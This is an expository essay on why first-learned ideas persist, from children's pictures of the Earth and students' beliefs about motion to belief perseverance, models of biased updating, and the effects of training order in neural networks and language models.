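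On a questionnaire about the Earth, 29 astronomers answered that people live "only on the top of the earth" and 17 answered "all around" (some chose both). Twenty-one said the Earth has an end or edge, and 25 said it does not. About half of their answers on its shape were "oval like a flattened ball", which is more accurate than "round like a ball" but was counted as unscientific. One astronomer warned that anyone using the questionnaire would "deduce completely erroneous ideas about children's answers".

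Nobes and colleagues then scored the astronomers as Vosniadou and Brewer had scored the children, using the more scientific answer whenever someone gave two. They compared the results with a 2009 study of children aged six and seven:

| Group | Questions | Classed as having the scientific picture |
|---|---|---|
| 42 astronomers | Original | 43% |
| 42 children | Original | 38% |
| 85 children | Reworded | 54% |

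The reworded test also reduced the share of children who drew a flat, double or hollow Earth from 31% to 8%. It asked them to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship, which is a strong hint, and a child who believed in two Earths could describe the one in the sky correctly. But these children also did better on other questions. For example, 76% said there is sky or space below the Earth, compared with 48% of those who heard the original wording.

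The astronomers' answers are weaker evidence against the hollow sphere than they first appear. Those not classed as scientific were all classed as inconsistent, rather than as describing a flat, double or hollow Earth. Confusing questions can easily make a person's answers inconsistent, but it is harder to see how they could lead 12 children to describe the same hollow ball.

Nobes and colleagues reply that such patterns also arise by chance. When Frède and others repeated the original interview in 2011, they found similar pictures with the original scoring, but in a statistical test the naive ones were no more common than chance would produce. Allowing one mismatch makes chance patterns much more likely. If each of a child's seven answers independently has an 80% chance of fitting some picture, all seven will fit 21% of the time, but at least six will fit 58% of the time.

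Children also do much better when they can choose between answers. In a study summarized in The Psychologist, children ranked pictures of the Earth by how realistic they looked. All of them put the sphere first, and none of their rankings fitted a naive model. Yet children can choose the right picture without understanding much. *Learning About the Earth's Shape and Gravity* (Agan and Sneider, 2004) cites a study by Nobes and others in which 86% of children said the Earth is shaped like a ball, and nearly half said a person could fall off its edge.

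Vosniadou's group compared open questions with a choice of answers in *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy* (2004). Among 72 children in Athens, open questions again produced the naive models, while a choice of answers gave different results. Swedish researchers had found that children made hardly any mistakes with a globe in front of them. But in *Reconsidering the role of artifacts in reasoning* (2005), Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki found that many children with a globe took some answers from it and others from their earlier ideas, apparently without noticing.

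Children may seem to believe in two Earths partly because "earth" can mean either the planet or the ground. The anthropologist Tim Ingold argues that a girl called Darcy, who said that the earth was round and the ground was flat, was consistent on her own terms. But one study used "world" instead of "earth" in half of its interviews and found no difference, though it gave the children a choice of answers. Some children probably do imagine a hollow Earth, but far fewer than the one in five that Vosniadou and Brewer found. On the reworded test, only two of 85 children drew one.

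### One theory or many pieces

Vosniadou thinks that a child needs something like a theory to invent a hollow Earth, though a very sketchy one that the child could not put into words. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013), in *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, argue that children sort things into broad kinds from infancy. They class the Earth with ordinary objects such as stones and tables, so they assume that it is solid, still and in need of support. To learn astronomy they have to reclassify the Earth, and this is slow because so many other beliefs depend on the old category.

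The psychologist Michelene Chi also attributes stubborn mistakes to wrong categories. She thinks students misunderstand heat, force and electricity because they treat them as things when they are processes. Vosniadou and Skopeliti agree about the categories but say that Chi describes the mistake without explaining why so many people make it. They don't regard the child's category as a mistake given the child's everyday experience, which keeps confirming it.

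Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks early knowledge is a large collection of small expectations, each drawn from many ordinary events, rather than a theory that has to be overturned. People expect, for instance, that more effort gets a bigger result, that a struck bell's sound fades, or that two opposing pushes cancel out. He thinks none of these is simply false, and that people go wrong when a situation brings the wrong one to mind. A small change in the situation may bring up another. Nobes and colleagues take a similar view of children's ideas about the Earth, but think children get the pieces mostly from other people rather than from experience.

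In 2004 diSessa and two colleagues tried to reproduce a Greek study, co-written by Vosniadou, that had classified nearly all its children as holding one of a few consistent meanings of the word "force". They found little of that consistency among American students.

This doesn't refute Vosniadou, because her theory also allows for children to hold inconsistent ideas. A child who thinks the sun goes behind the mountains at night may add that the Earth turns, without noticing that one explanation makes the other unnecessary. But if lessons cause the inconsistency, it should become more common after children start school. In the day-and-night study it did, with mixed explanations from two first-graders, seven third-graders and seven fifth-graders. Among the same children, however, the number with no consistent picture of the Earth's shape fell from seven in the first grade to two in each of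 the later grades. Vosniadou's theory can accommodate both results, so it is difficult to test with either.

### A ball in the air

Researchers make the same argument about mechanics, where the students are older and the tests are better. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about 30 questions that need almost no calculation. The wrong options are mistakes students often make when explaining things in their own words.

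In one question, students choose which forces act on a ball that has been thrown straight up and has left the hand, ignoring the air. The correct answer is gravity alone, but many students choose gravity plus an upward force from the throw that gradually runs out as the ball rises.

A ball thrown upward needs no upward force to keep it rising after it leaves the hand. Gravity reduces its upward speed by about 5 metres per second every half second. A ball thrown at 10 metres per second is therefore rising at 5 after half a second, has stopped after one second, and is falling at 5 after one and a half. Its velocity changes by the same amount in each interval, so the force on it is the same on the way up, at the top and on the way down.

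The psychologist Michael McCloskey thought that people who believe in the upward force hold a consistent theory, much like the medieval idea that a thrower gives an object a store of "impetus". One of diSessa's interviews suggests otherwise. A university student first explained correctly that only gravity acts on the ball. When the interviewer asked what happens at the top of the throw, she described an upward force that gravity balances there. The question probably reminded her of balancing, and she made up the force to have something to balance. In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller also found that students' answers to different questions on the inventory were only loosely related, which is hard to explain if a single wrong theory produces them.

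Teachers can use the test without settling this dispute. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake compared results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in total, mostly using the Force Concept Inventory. Since classes started at different levels, he measured how much of the possible improvement each one made:

gain = (average score after − average score before) / (100% − average score before)

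The 14 courses taught mainly by lectures had an average gain of 0.23, and the other 48 averaged 0.48. In those 48, students spent at least part of their time working on problems or experiments and got immediate feedback from teachers or from each other. A class that began at 40% would finish at about 54% with a gain of 0.23 and 69% with a gain of 0.48.

Hake relied on teachers to send him their results, and those whose new methods had failed may not have done so. The more active courses may also have had keener teachers. But none of the lecture courses reached a gain of 0.3, and other studies also favoured active methods. In 2014, Scott Freeman and others reviewed 225 studies across science, engineering and mathematics and found that about 34% of students failed lecture courses, compared with 22% in courses with more active methods. The selection of teachers is unlikely to explain all of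 this. Even so, by the end of the typical active course in Hake's survey, students still got wrong about half of what they had got wrong at the start.

### Replaced or only suppressed?

Students who learn the right answer may still keep the old idea. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults with years of science education to judge statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements fitted both intuition and science, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others of the same form put intuition and science in conflict, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". People were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy and mechanics to germs and fractions. In 2016 Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington found the same pattern in people with an average age of 65, who had learned most of this science more than 40 years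 earlier.

Naive ideas can also affect scientists' judgments. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted more of these mistaken appeals to purpose when they had only about three seconds to answer. In 2021 Geneviève Allaire-Duquette and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people with physics doctorates while showing them common naive ideas about science. They too were slower and less accurate on these than on matched statements. Frontal brain regions that help people hold back a response were also more active, though this happens in many difficult tasks.

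These results suggest that people keep an early idea and learn to overrule it, much as they may go on using a claim after it has been retracted. But a slow answer can have other causes. For example, 36 of the 44 astronomers said that the sun moves, because it travels around the galaxy. An expert may therefore hesitate over a short statement about the sun while working out what it means. This kind of ambiguity could exaggerate the pattern across the ten subjects, though it can't explain all of it.

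People can also hold two ideas and use one or the other depending on the setting, without having to suppress either. Nobes and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged seven to 11 heard a story about a grandparent's death. The children tended to say that both body and mind had stopped working if the story included a doctor, but many said that the mind carried on if it included a priest.

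For most purposes this is a mild kind of lock-in. The scientists in these studies knew the right answer and could give it when they had time, just as the entrepreneurs who spent longer on the full table mostly stopped relying on colour. The old idea matters more when people have to decide quickly or have no cue that the question is scientific.

### Which lessons work

Telling young children the facts clearly has had disappointing results. Agan and Sneider describe a 1976 experiment by Joseph Nussbaum and Joseph Novak, who gave 26 second-graders a recorded lesson with a globe, 3-D slides and photographs taken by astronauts. Afterwards the children understood the Earth's shape and gravity no better than 26 who had not had the lesson. After an improved version of the lesson in 1983, only about 15% of one class reached full understanding.

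Sneider and Ohadi had much more success in *Unraveling students' misconceptions about the earth's shape and gravity* (1998), with 539 pupils in grades four to eight. The pupils began by drawing how people long ago might have explained the sun's return each morning. They then wrote down answers to questions about the Earth and argued over them in small groups with a transparent globe. The teacher led a class discussion without saying who was right, and only a day or two later explained what Aristotle and Newton would have answered. Aristotle would have said that a rock dropped down a hole through the whole Earth would stop at the centre, and Newton that it would shoot past and swing back and forth.

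Two to three weeks after the unit, 72% of the fourth- and fifth-graders reached the top level on the Earth's shape and 67% on gravity. They had caught up with pupils three years older who had taken the same lessons. At the two sites with comparison groups, pupils who did not have the lessons made no progress. The pupils who took the unit were older than Nussbaum's, spent far longer on the subject and had specially trained teachers, so the arguing may not account for all of their progress. Sneider helped write the unit, the study and the later review that recommends it.

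Nobes and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their results that if children have no strong belief in a flat Earth, teachers don't need to spend time dislodging one and should concentrate on giving clear information. The obvious test would be to try both approaches on similar classes and then assess the children with both open and multiple-choice questions, but nobody seems to have done this.

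The lock-in of children's early ideas about the Earth can't be very strong, because several weeks of good teaching were enough for most children of about ten to overcome it. Ideas about motion seem harder to change, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison. One reason may be that nothing a child does depends on the shape of the planet, whereas anyone who pushes a chair across a room sees it stop as soon as they let go. Unless physics students have learned to recognise the effect of friction, they see apparent evidence every day that motion needs a constant push.

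## First impressions that survive correction

Naive ideas about motion last partly because daily life seems to confirm them. But people can also hold on to an idea they picked up minutes ago, even after learning that the evidence for it was fake. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. It is a practical problem for them because many of their experiments mislead participants about their own abilities, and an explanation at the end is supposed to undo the effect.

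### Real and fake suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The researchers had decided at random who would appear to do well or badly. They later explained this to some participants, who understood and accepted it. Among them, those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher than those who had "failed" did, and expected to do better in future.

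In the second experiment, observers watched the session and overheard the explanation. They also kept their first impressions of the person they had watched, although their own self-esteem was not at stake.

According to Greenspan and Loftus (2022), the effect survived the standard explanation, but a "process" version that also discussed how such impressions persist worked better. Most early research on other kinds of deception also found that standard explanations did not fully correct the false impression.

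Bad feelings can last too. In a 2018 thesis, Miketta described a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players seemed to exclude some participants. Those participants felt worse, and an improved explanation did not change this. Some after-effects lasted for several hours. Low self-ratings after an invented failure may therefore partly reflect low mood, though mood can't explain what the observers thought.

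### Two firefighters

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested a belief that few participants had reason to care about. They gave 60 Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to five dilemmas that had a risky and a cautious option. For half of the students the successful man took risks, and for the other half he was cautious. All the students then explained the pattern in writing. Two-thirds then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence, had shown other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the truth themselves.

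In a second experiment, also with 60 students, some learned the truth without having written an explanation. In both experiments, the students finally estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would choose the risky option. The table shows the first estimate minus the second, in percentage points:

| | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Gap |
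|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, explained, never corrected | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| First experiment, explained, then corrected | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| Second experiment, never corrected | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Second experiment, explained, then corrected | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Second experiment, corrected, no explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Over half of the gap remained after the correction in the first experiment, whereas a fully effective correction would have reduced it to about zero. In the second experiment, about two-thirds remained among students who had written an explanation and about half among those who had not. These fractions are rough because each group had only 10 or 20 students. The extra effect of writing an explanation could be due to chance on this measure alone, but it was clear when Anderson and colleagues combined all three of their measures.

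Some students wrote that a good firefighter braves danger to save people from a burning building, while others wrote that a good firefighter weighs the risks and a reckless one endangers everybody. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on the invented cases. In the first experiment, students who gave general reasons like these kept more of their belief than students who merely restated the two cases. The link was weaker in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

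Keeping such a belief is partly reasonable. If false evidence makes you think of a good argument, the argument is still good without it. But the argument these students thought of depended on the cases they happened to see. Suppose there is one good argument on each side, and each favours its side by 2 to 1. Someone who starts out 50% confident in one side and thinks of only the argument for it becomes 67% confident, while someone who thinks of both arguments stays at 50%. Students who knew that others had seen the opposite cases therefore had good reason to look for the other argument. One student, who had seen the successful risk-taker, instead told the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

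The students might also have doubted the correction, since it came from people who had just admitted deceiving them. When the researchers checked, every student could describe the correction accurately and none expressed suspicion, though some may have been too polite to.

Forgetting is another possible cause. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer point out in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs* that people can't keep track of every reason for every belief, so they may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. This could explain many stubborn beliefs in ordinary life, but these students had read about the firefighters only a short time before.

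### Explaining the opposite

If people keep a belief because they have explained it, explaining the opposite might weaken it. Anderson and colleagues suggested this in 1980, and *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) cites three later studies in which it worked. In those studies, after the retraction, people imagined evidence for the other view and wrote down why it might be true. Anderson also found that explaining both possibilities before seeing any evidence helped.

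Siebert and Siebert compared this remedy with two others in an experiment with 251 people. Explaining the opposite had a medium-sized effect, as did training people to recognize belief perseverance. Counter-speech, in which someone else supplies the case against the false claim, had a very large effect and took recipients less effort. However, the researchers measured success by how close people's opinions came to those they held before the misinformation. A persuasive opposing message can restore those opinions without making people better at correcting their own beliefs.

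In a follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) found belief perseverance in 364 of 876 people (42%). The rest may have accepted the retraction, or the false information may never have changed their minds.

### How a wrong belief can sustain itself

People in these experiments got no new evidence about the question after the correction. In ordinary life more evidence usually arrives, and it should eventually correct a mistaken first impression. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) worked out when it would fail to.

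They imagine a teacher who wants to know whether Marta or Bart is the more able pupil. Each piece of work points to the right pupil 60% of the time. The teacher starts with no opinion and reads the first piece correctly. From then on, the teacher mistakes 30% of the work that contradicts their current opinion for support. The teacher doesn't know this and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

If Marta is more able but the teacher favours Bart, 40% of the work supports the teacher's view. The teacher also misreads 30% of the remaining 60% as support, and so sees support in 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of all the work. A teacher who correctly favours Marta sees support in 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 72%.

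The teacher's confidence depends on the lead, which is the number of pieces that seemed to favour one pupil minus the number that seemed to favour the other. A lead of one makes the teacher 60% sure, a lead of five 88%, and a lead of ten 98%. Let p be the share of work that seems to support the current opinion, and r the chance that a lead of one ever falls back to zero. Either the next piece removes the lead at once, or the lead grows to two and must then fall by one twice. Therefore

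r = (1 − p) + p × r²,

which gives r = (1 − p)/p when p is above one half. For a wrong opinion this is 0.42/0.58, or 0.724, and for a right one it is 0.28/0.72, or 0.389. So each time the teacher adopts the wrong opinion, there is a 27.6% chance that they will never give it up.

A teacher whose lead falls to zero has no opinion again and starts afresh. If W is the chance of ending up permanently wrong from that point, then

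W = 0.4 × (0.276 + 0.724W) + 0.6 × 0.389W,

because the next piece of work is misleading 40% of the time. Solving this gives W = 0.231, or about 23%. A teacher whose first piece of work was misleading ends up permanently wrong with probability 0.276 + 0.724 × 0.231, or 44%. For one whose first piece pointed the right way, the figure is 0.389 × 0.231, or 9%. Rabin and Schrag's own results are 18% overall when the learner misreads a quarter of contrary evidence and 26% when it is a third, so 23% fits between them.

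The same calculation for other rates of misreading gives:

| Contrary evidence misread | Permanently wrong, overall | After a misleading first signal | After a correct first signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 9% | 16% | 4% |
| 30% | 23% | 44% | 9% |
| 50% | 34% | 72% | 8% |
| 100% | 40% | 100% | 0% |

A wrong belief can last for ever only if the learner sees support for it more than half the time. This happens when

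misreading rate > 1 − 1/(2 × accuracy),

where accuracy is the share of signals that point the right way. At 60% accuracy, misreading just over one contrary signal in six is enough. At 90% it takes 44%, while at 51% it takes only 2%, so the danger is greatest when the evidence is weak. Learners who overlook contrary evidence, without mistaking it for support, can also get stuck, but they have to do it twice as often. At 60% accuracy they would have to miss more than a third of it.

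Teachers who knew how often they misread could correct a wrong first impression. They would expect 28% of the work to seem to contradict their impression if it was right and 42% if it was wrong, so they could tell which after reading enough of it. The model also predicts that people who have only recently changed their minds will often be less sure of the new view than they should be, because until then they had been misreading evidence for it.

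Unlike the people in the model, real people may misread evidence at a varying rate and may run out of independent evidence. Experiments are needed to measure how often they misread it.

### Misreading or reasonable doubt?

Rabin and Schrag describe a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross in which 70 students judged a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some saw her playing in a well-off suburb and read that her parents were graduates with white-collar jobs. Others saw her in a poor part of a city and read that her parents had blue-collar jobs. Half of each group made their judgment straight away, and the rest first watched a film of her answering questions with mixed success. The figures are school grades:

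| | Suburban background | Inner-city background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film of her answers | 4.29 | 3.90 | 0.39 |
| After the film of her answers | 4.67 | 3.71 | 0.96 |

Everyone who watched the second film saw the same answers, yet the gap more than doubled. It can be sensible to interpret an unclear answer using what you already know, as when a teacher gives a strong pupil the benefit of the doubt. Rabin and Schrag explain that the mistake is to count that generous reading as further evidence that the pupil is strong.

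In a better-known experiment from 1979, Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters crime, and the two sides ended further apart. This result is harder to interpret because the participants had taken their sides long before, and whatever led them to do so could also have affected how they judged the research. Darley and Gross created the first impressions themselves in otherwise similar groups, so their result is better evidence that the impression caused the misreading.

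Reasonable doubt about a surprising source weakens contrary evidence without turning it into support. Suppose you are 90% sure of something, and a source that contradicts you is equally likely to be right nine times in ten or to be guessing. By Bayes' rule, you should become more suspicious of the source, but your confidence should still fall to 79%.

Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, measured doubt about the source separately. They had 64 students estimate quantities such as the heights of houses, and after each estimate gave them a made-up score comparing them with other students. For two of the four kinds of question, the researchers warned that a computer might have altered the score, and asked each time whether the student thought it had. When students thought so, they changed their expectations about half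 as much as they did otherwise.

Learning less from a score you distrust is sensible. But the students were also more likely to blame the computer when a score was worse than they had expected. This is harder to justify, because the warning had said that the computer might raise scores in one category and lower them in another, and the good and bad surprises were of similar size. Still, the students were not simply flattering themselves, since overall they changed their expectations more after disappointing scores than after pleasing ones.

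People can also stop revising a first impression without misreading any evidence. Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures slowly come into focus. Less than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture eventually identified it, compared with over half of those who started when it was clearer. The first group saw everything the second did, and more. Guessing early from a poor picture apparently kept them from recognising the clearer one.

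Less is known about how common this is when people have money at stake, but Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found signs of it in an experiment on financial advice. Almost two-thirds of their participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

### When the scores turn round

Beliefs about one's own ability can start to settle within one session. Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, gave 99 people a similar estimation task with invented scores. In one category, 70% of each person's scores were better than they expected, and in another category, 70% were worse. The researchers secretly swapped the two categories for a second session, up to a day later.

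Schröder and colleagues estimated each person's learning rate, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from how much of the gap between expected and actual score that person closed each time. On average the rate was 0.16 lower in the second session. People who began that session more confident changed their expectations less. In both sessions, people who expected less of themselves learned relatively more from bad scores than from good ones. These correlations were weak, between about 0.2 and 0.35.

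Slower learning may be rational. Someone who thinks their ability is fixed might sensibly average all their scores. The 21st score would then close only 1/21, or about 5%, of the gap between it and the previous average. Schröder and colleagues accept that growing confidence may protect people from reacting to random noise. They also had no group whose scores didn't reverse, so we can't tell how much learning would have slowed anyway. But averaging would not make people with low expectations learn relatively more from bad scores, so that finding is better evidence of bias.

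The researchers also set each score relative to the person's own recent expectations. People who received the good and bad scores in opposite orders therefore got different scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of order alone.

### When the latest news counts most

*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models the opposite mistake. People in the model underuse their prior beliefs whenever new information arrives, so their opinions mostly reflect the latest evidence.

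In a simple version, learners take the square root of their prior odds before applying new evidence. Suppose they start at even odds and see evidence of 4 to 1 for a claim and 3 to 1 against it. They finish at 40% if the favourable evidence comes first and at 70% if it comes last, whereas an ideal learner reaches 57% in either order. Supportive evidence can even weaken a belief. Someone who is 90% sure and gets evidence that favours the claim 2 to 1 drops to 86%, because their odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1 before the evidence doubles them.

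Such learners don't get locked in, because the old evidence keeps fading, but they also never become certain. If every signal favours the true answer by 1.5 to 1, as in the teacher's case, even an endless run of correct signals leaves them no more than 69% sure.

People's reactions to invented scores also fit a model in which recent information counts most. In the model that best fitted Mayer and colleagues' data, a typical student who got a disappointing score closed about 24% of the gap between the score they expected and the one they got. If every score had this effect, the latest would count about 16 times as much as one ten trials earlier. But none of the models they compared allowed learning to slow down during the session, so early scores may have counted for more than this calculation implies.

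Whether the first or the latest information has more influence may depend on how clear it is. Rabin and Schrag think people are most likely to misread evidence that needs interpretation. They expect a teacher's first impression of a student to affect the marking of an ambiguous answer more than the marking of a multiple-choice test. A plain numerical score is also hard to mistake for its opposite, though people can still blame the computer for it. Testing this idea would require presenting the same clear and unclear evidence in both orders, which none of these experiments did.

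## Artificial neural networks trained in different orders

Researchers can copy an untrained artificial neural network, train each copy on the same examples in a different order and compare the results. Psychologists can't make this comparison with one person, because seeing the evidence in the first order changes the person.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, the program compares each answer with the right one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and training can take hundreds. The network stores what it learns in its weights, so learning something new means changing many of the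 same weights that store what it learned earlier.

### Words learned early

People recognise and say words they learned early in life faster than words they learned later. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, reproduced this effect in neural networks. Each network learned to turn strings of ones and zeros into versions with a random 10% of the digits changed. They trained the networks on one set of strings, added a second set halfway through and kept training on both. The first set kept its advantage even when the networks saw the later strings much more often overall.

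Ellis and Lambon Ralph attribute this to a gradual loss of plasticity. In networks of this kind, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the size of each correction is proportional to

error × output × (1 − output).

A unit at 0.5 that should be at 1 gets a correction of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If early training has pushed the unit to 0.01, the error is almost twice as large, but the correction is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The unit therefore moves towards the right answer about 13 times more slowly.

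One fix is to add 0.1 to the "output × (1 − output)" part, to keep the correction from shrinking to almost nothing. In this example, the two corrections become 0.175 and 0.109. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, report that this removed the advantage of early items in their own networks. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had still found an advantage after a similar change, so the formula is probably not the whole explanation.

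It also matters whether what a network learns early helps it learn later material. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, taught networks to pronounce 68 short words. Half the words appeared mostly early in training and half mostly late, but both halves appeared equally often overall. In one version, the two halves shared no letter or sound in the same position. In the other, they used the same letters and sounds in different combinations.

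| | Exposures needed per early word | Exposures needed per late word | Final error, early words | Final error, late words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with nothing in common | 242 | 270 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Lists with the same letters and sounds | 262 | 52 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

When the lists overlapped, the network learned each late word in a fifth of the exposures and ended up equally good at both lists. When they didn't, the early words kept an advantage, but a small one, since the network ended up pronouncing every word correctly. In a larger simulation with nearly 3,000 ordinary English words, early exposure made no lasting difference, because English spelling is regular enough that learning most words helps with others.

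People show a similar pattern. According to *Two words as one*, the advantage of words learned early is larger in naming pictures, where nothing about a picture of a dog suggests the sound "dog", than in reading words aloud. But *Age-of-acquisition affects object recognition and compound word identification* describes another possible reason for the advantage, that ideas learned early have more connections to other ideas. Both explanations may be right.

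### Blurred pictures and half the data

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by training networks to recognise objects in small pictures that were blurred at first. They blurred the pictures by shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again, then trained every network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was as much as three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm at around epoch 30 and little or none later in training.

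All the networks trained on the same number of sharp pictures after the blur ended, so a shortage of them can't explain the damage. Networks that started with upside-down pictures instead recovered quickly, and pure visual noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blur that they have no fine detail.

Early training data can make a network less accurate later, even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a network on half of a set of pictures until it had learned them, then continued with the full set. It classified 74.4% of new pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the full set from the start. Even a few epochs on the first half reduced the final accuracy somewhat. Ash and Adams could close the gap by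 changing the training settings, but then the network took about as long to train as one starting from scratch and seemed to have lost what it had learned from the first half.

Logistic regression, a much simpler method, suffered no significant harm. Its error has a single lowest point, while the error of a network with several layers can have many low points, and early training can help to decide which one the network settles in. This explanation is only a rough guide, because both of Ash and Adams's networks fitted their training images equally well and differed only in how they performed on new ones.

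### An agent that couldn't learn from its own data

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and trains on a stored record of what happened. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. After almost a million more steps, the agent had still not recovered.

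The beekeepers who avoided safe bees never got the evidence they needed. Nikishin and colleagues tested whether this agent had the same problem by studying another agent, which had done badly because they updated it nine times per step instead of once. They gave its stored data to a new, untrained network, which quickly came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough evidence but could no longer learn from it. A poor agent also tends to collect poorer data, so the two problems can make each other worse.

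Their remedy was to reset the network, or its last few layers, at regular intervals while keeping the stored record. A reset agent usually regained its old level within a few thousand steps and sometimes went well beyond it. On one set of control tasks, resets raised the typical score from 501 to 656. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, but resets also helped a second learning method on the same tasks and a third on Atari games.

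A network can also lose plasticity simply by learning for a long time. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better, and sometimes worse, than a linear network, which has no middle layers. The tasks did not get harder, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

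This is closer to ageing than to an order effect, because the damage seems to depend on how many tasks came before, not on which ones. Dohare and colleagues prevented it by resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. Keeping the weights small also helped. Ash and Adams had proposed a similar fix for their own problem, shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before training on new data.

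### English first or English second

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, asked whether larger networks suffer less from what they learn first. They compare two networks of the same size. One starts with the target material, on which they will test both, and the other starts with something else. Both then go through the same second stage, which is mostly target material, until they stop improving on it. Harwani and Zheng define

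primacy sensitivity = final error of the network that started with other material − final error of the network that started with the target.

If the first network gets 12% of the test wrong and the second 9%, the primacy sensitivity is 3 percentage points. A positive figure means that the early material did lasting harm.

The researchers first measured the effect of training order in small networks that classified pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. The networks were meant to learn the correct labels, but they also trained on real pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The first stage lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000, a quarter of them with new random labels. Narrow networks that began with random labels ended up much less accurate than those that began with correct ones. The difference almost disappeared in wide networks.

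Harwani and Zheng also recorded which units responded most strongly at the end of each stage. In narrow networks, many of the units most active on the random labels were later among the most active on the target. Wide networks relied more on different units. This fits the idea that a narrow network has to reuse units that are hard to retrain, while a wide one can use others. But the evidence is correlational, and Harwani and Zheng leave open why those units would be hard to retrain.

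They then trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. In the first half of training, each model was given English, computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three in four updates used English and the rest used the other material. At all three sizes, the models that started with something other than English ended up worse at predicting English than those that started with it.

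Harwani and Zheng trained their larger models for longer and on more data to test whether a large model with a correspondingly large task would still be sensitive to its early data, and found that it was. Because model size, training time and the amount of data increased together, the results don't show whether the effect shrinks with size.

Their remedy, "Exposure Therapy", mixes some of the later material, English, into training from the beginning. At each step, the model has a 30% chance of getting a batch of English instead of its scheduled batch. These batches come from a fixed sample of a tenth of the English data, and training takes no extra steps. In every combination they tested at 1 billion weights, mixing improved the model's English and its combined score on English and the other material.

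### How much of this is order?

The models that started with English also read more of it in total. From the training schedule, the shares of updates that were English come to:

| | First half | Second half | Whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other material first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other material first, with early mixing | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

The largest model received about 75,000 updates on English when English came first and about 32,000 in the other order. Some of the gap could therefore come from the amount of English in training rather than its timing. The same is true of the remedy's effect, since the remedy raised the amount of English by half. Even the better combined score might come from balance, because the test weighted English and the other material equally, and a split of 56 to 44 is closer to equal than 37.5 to 62.5.

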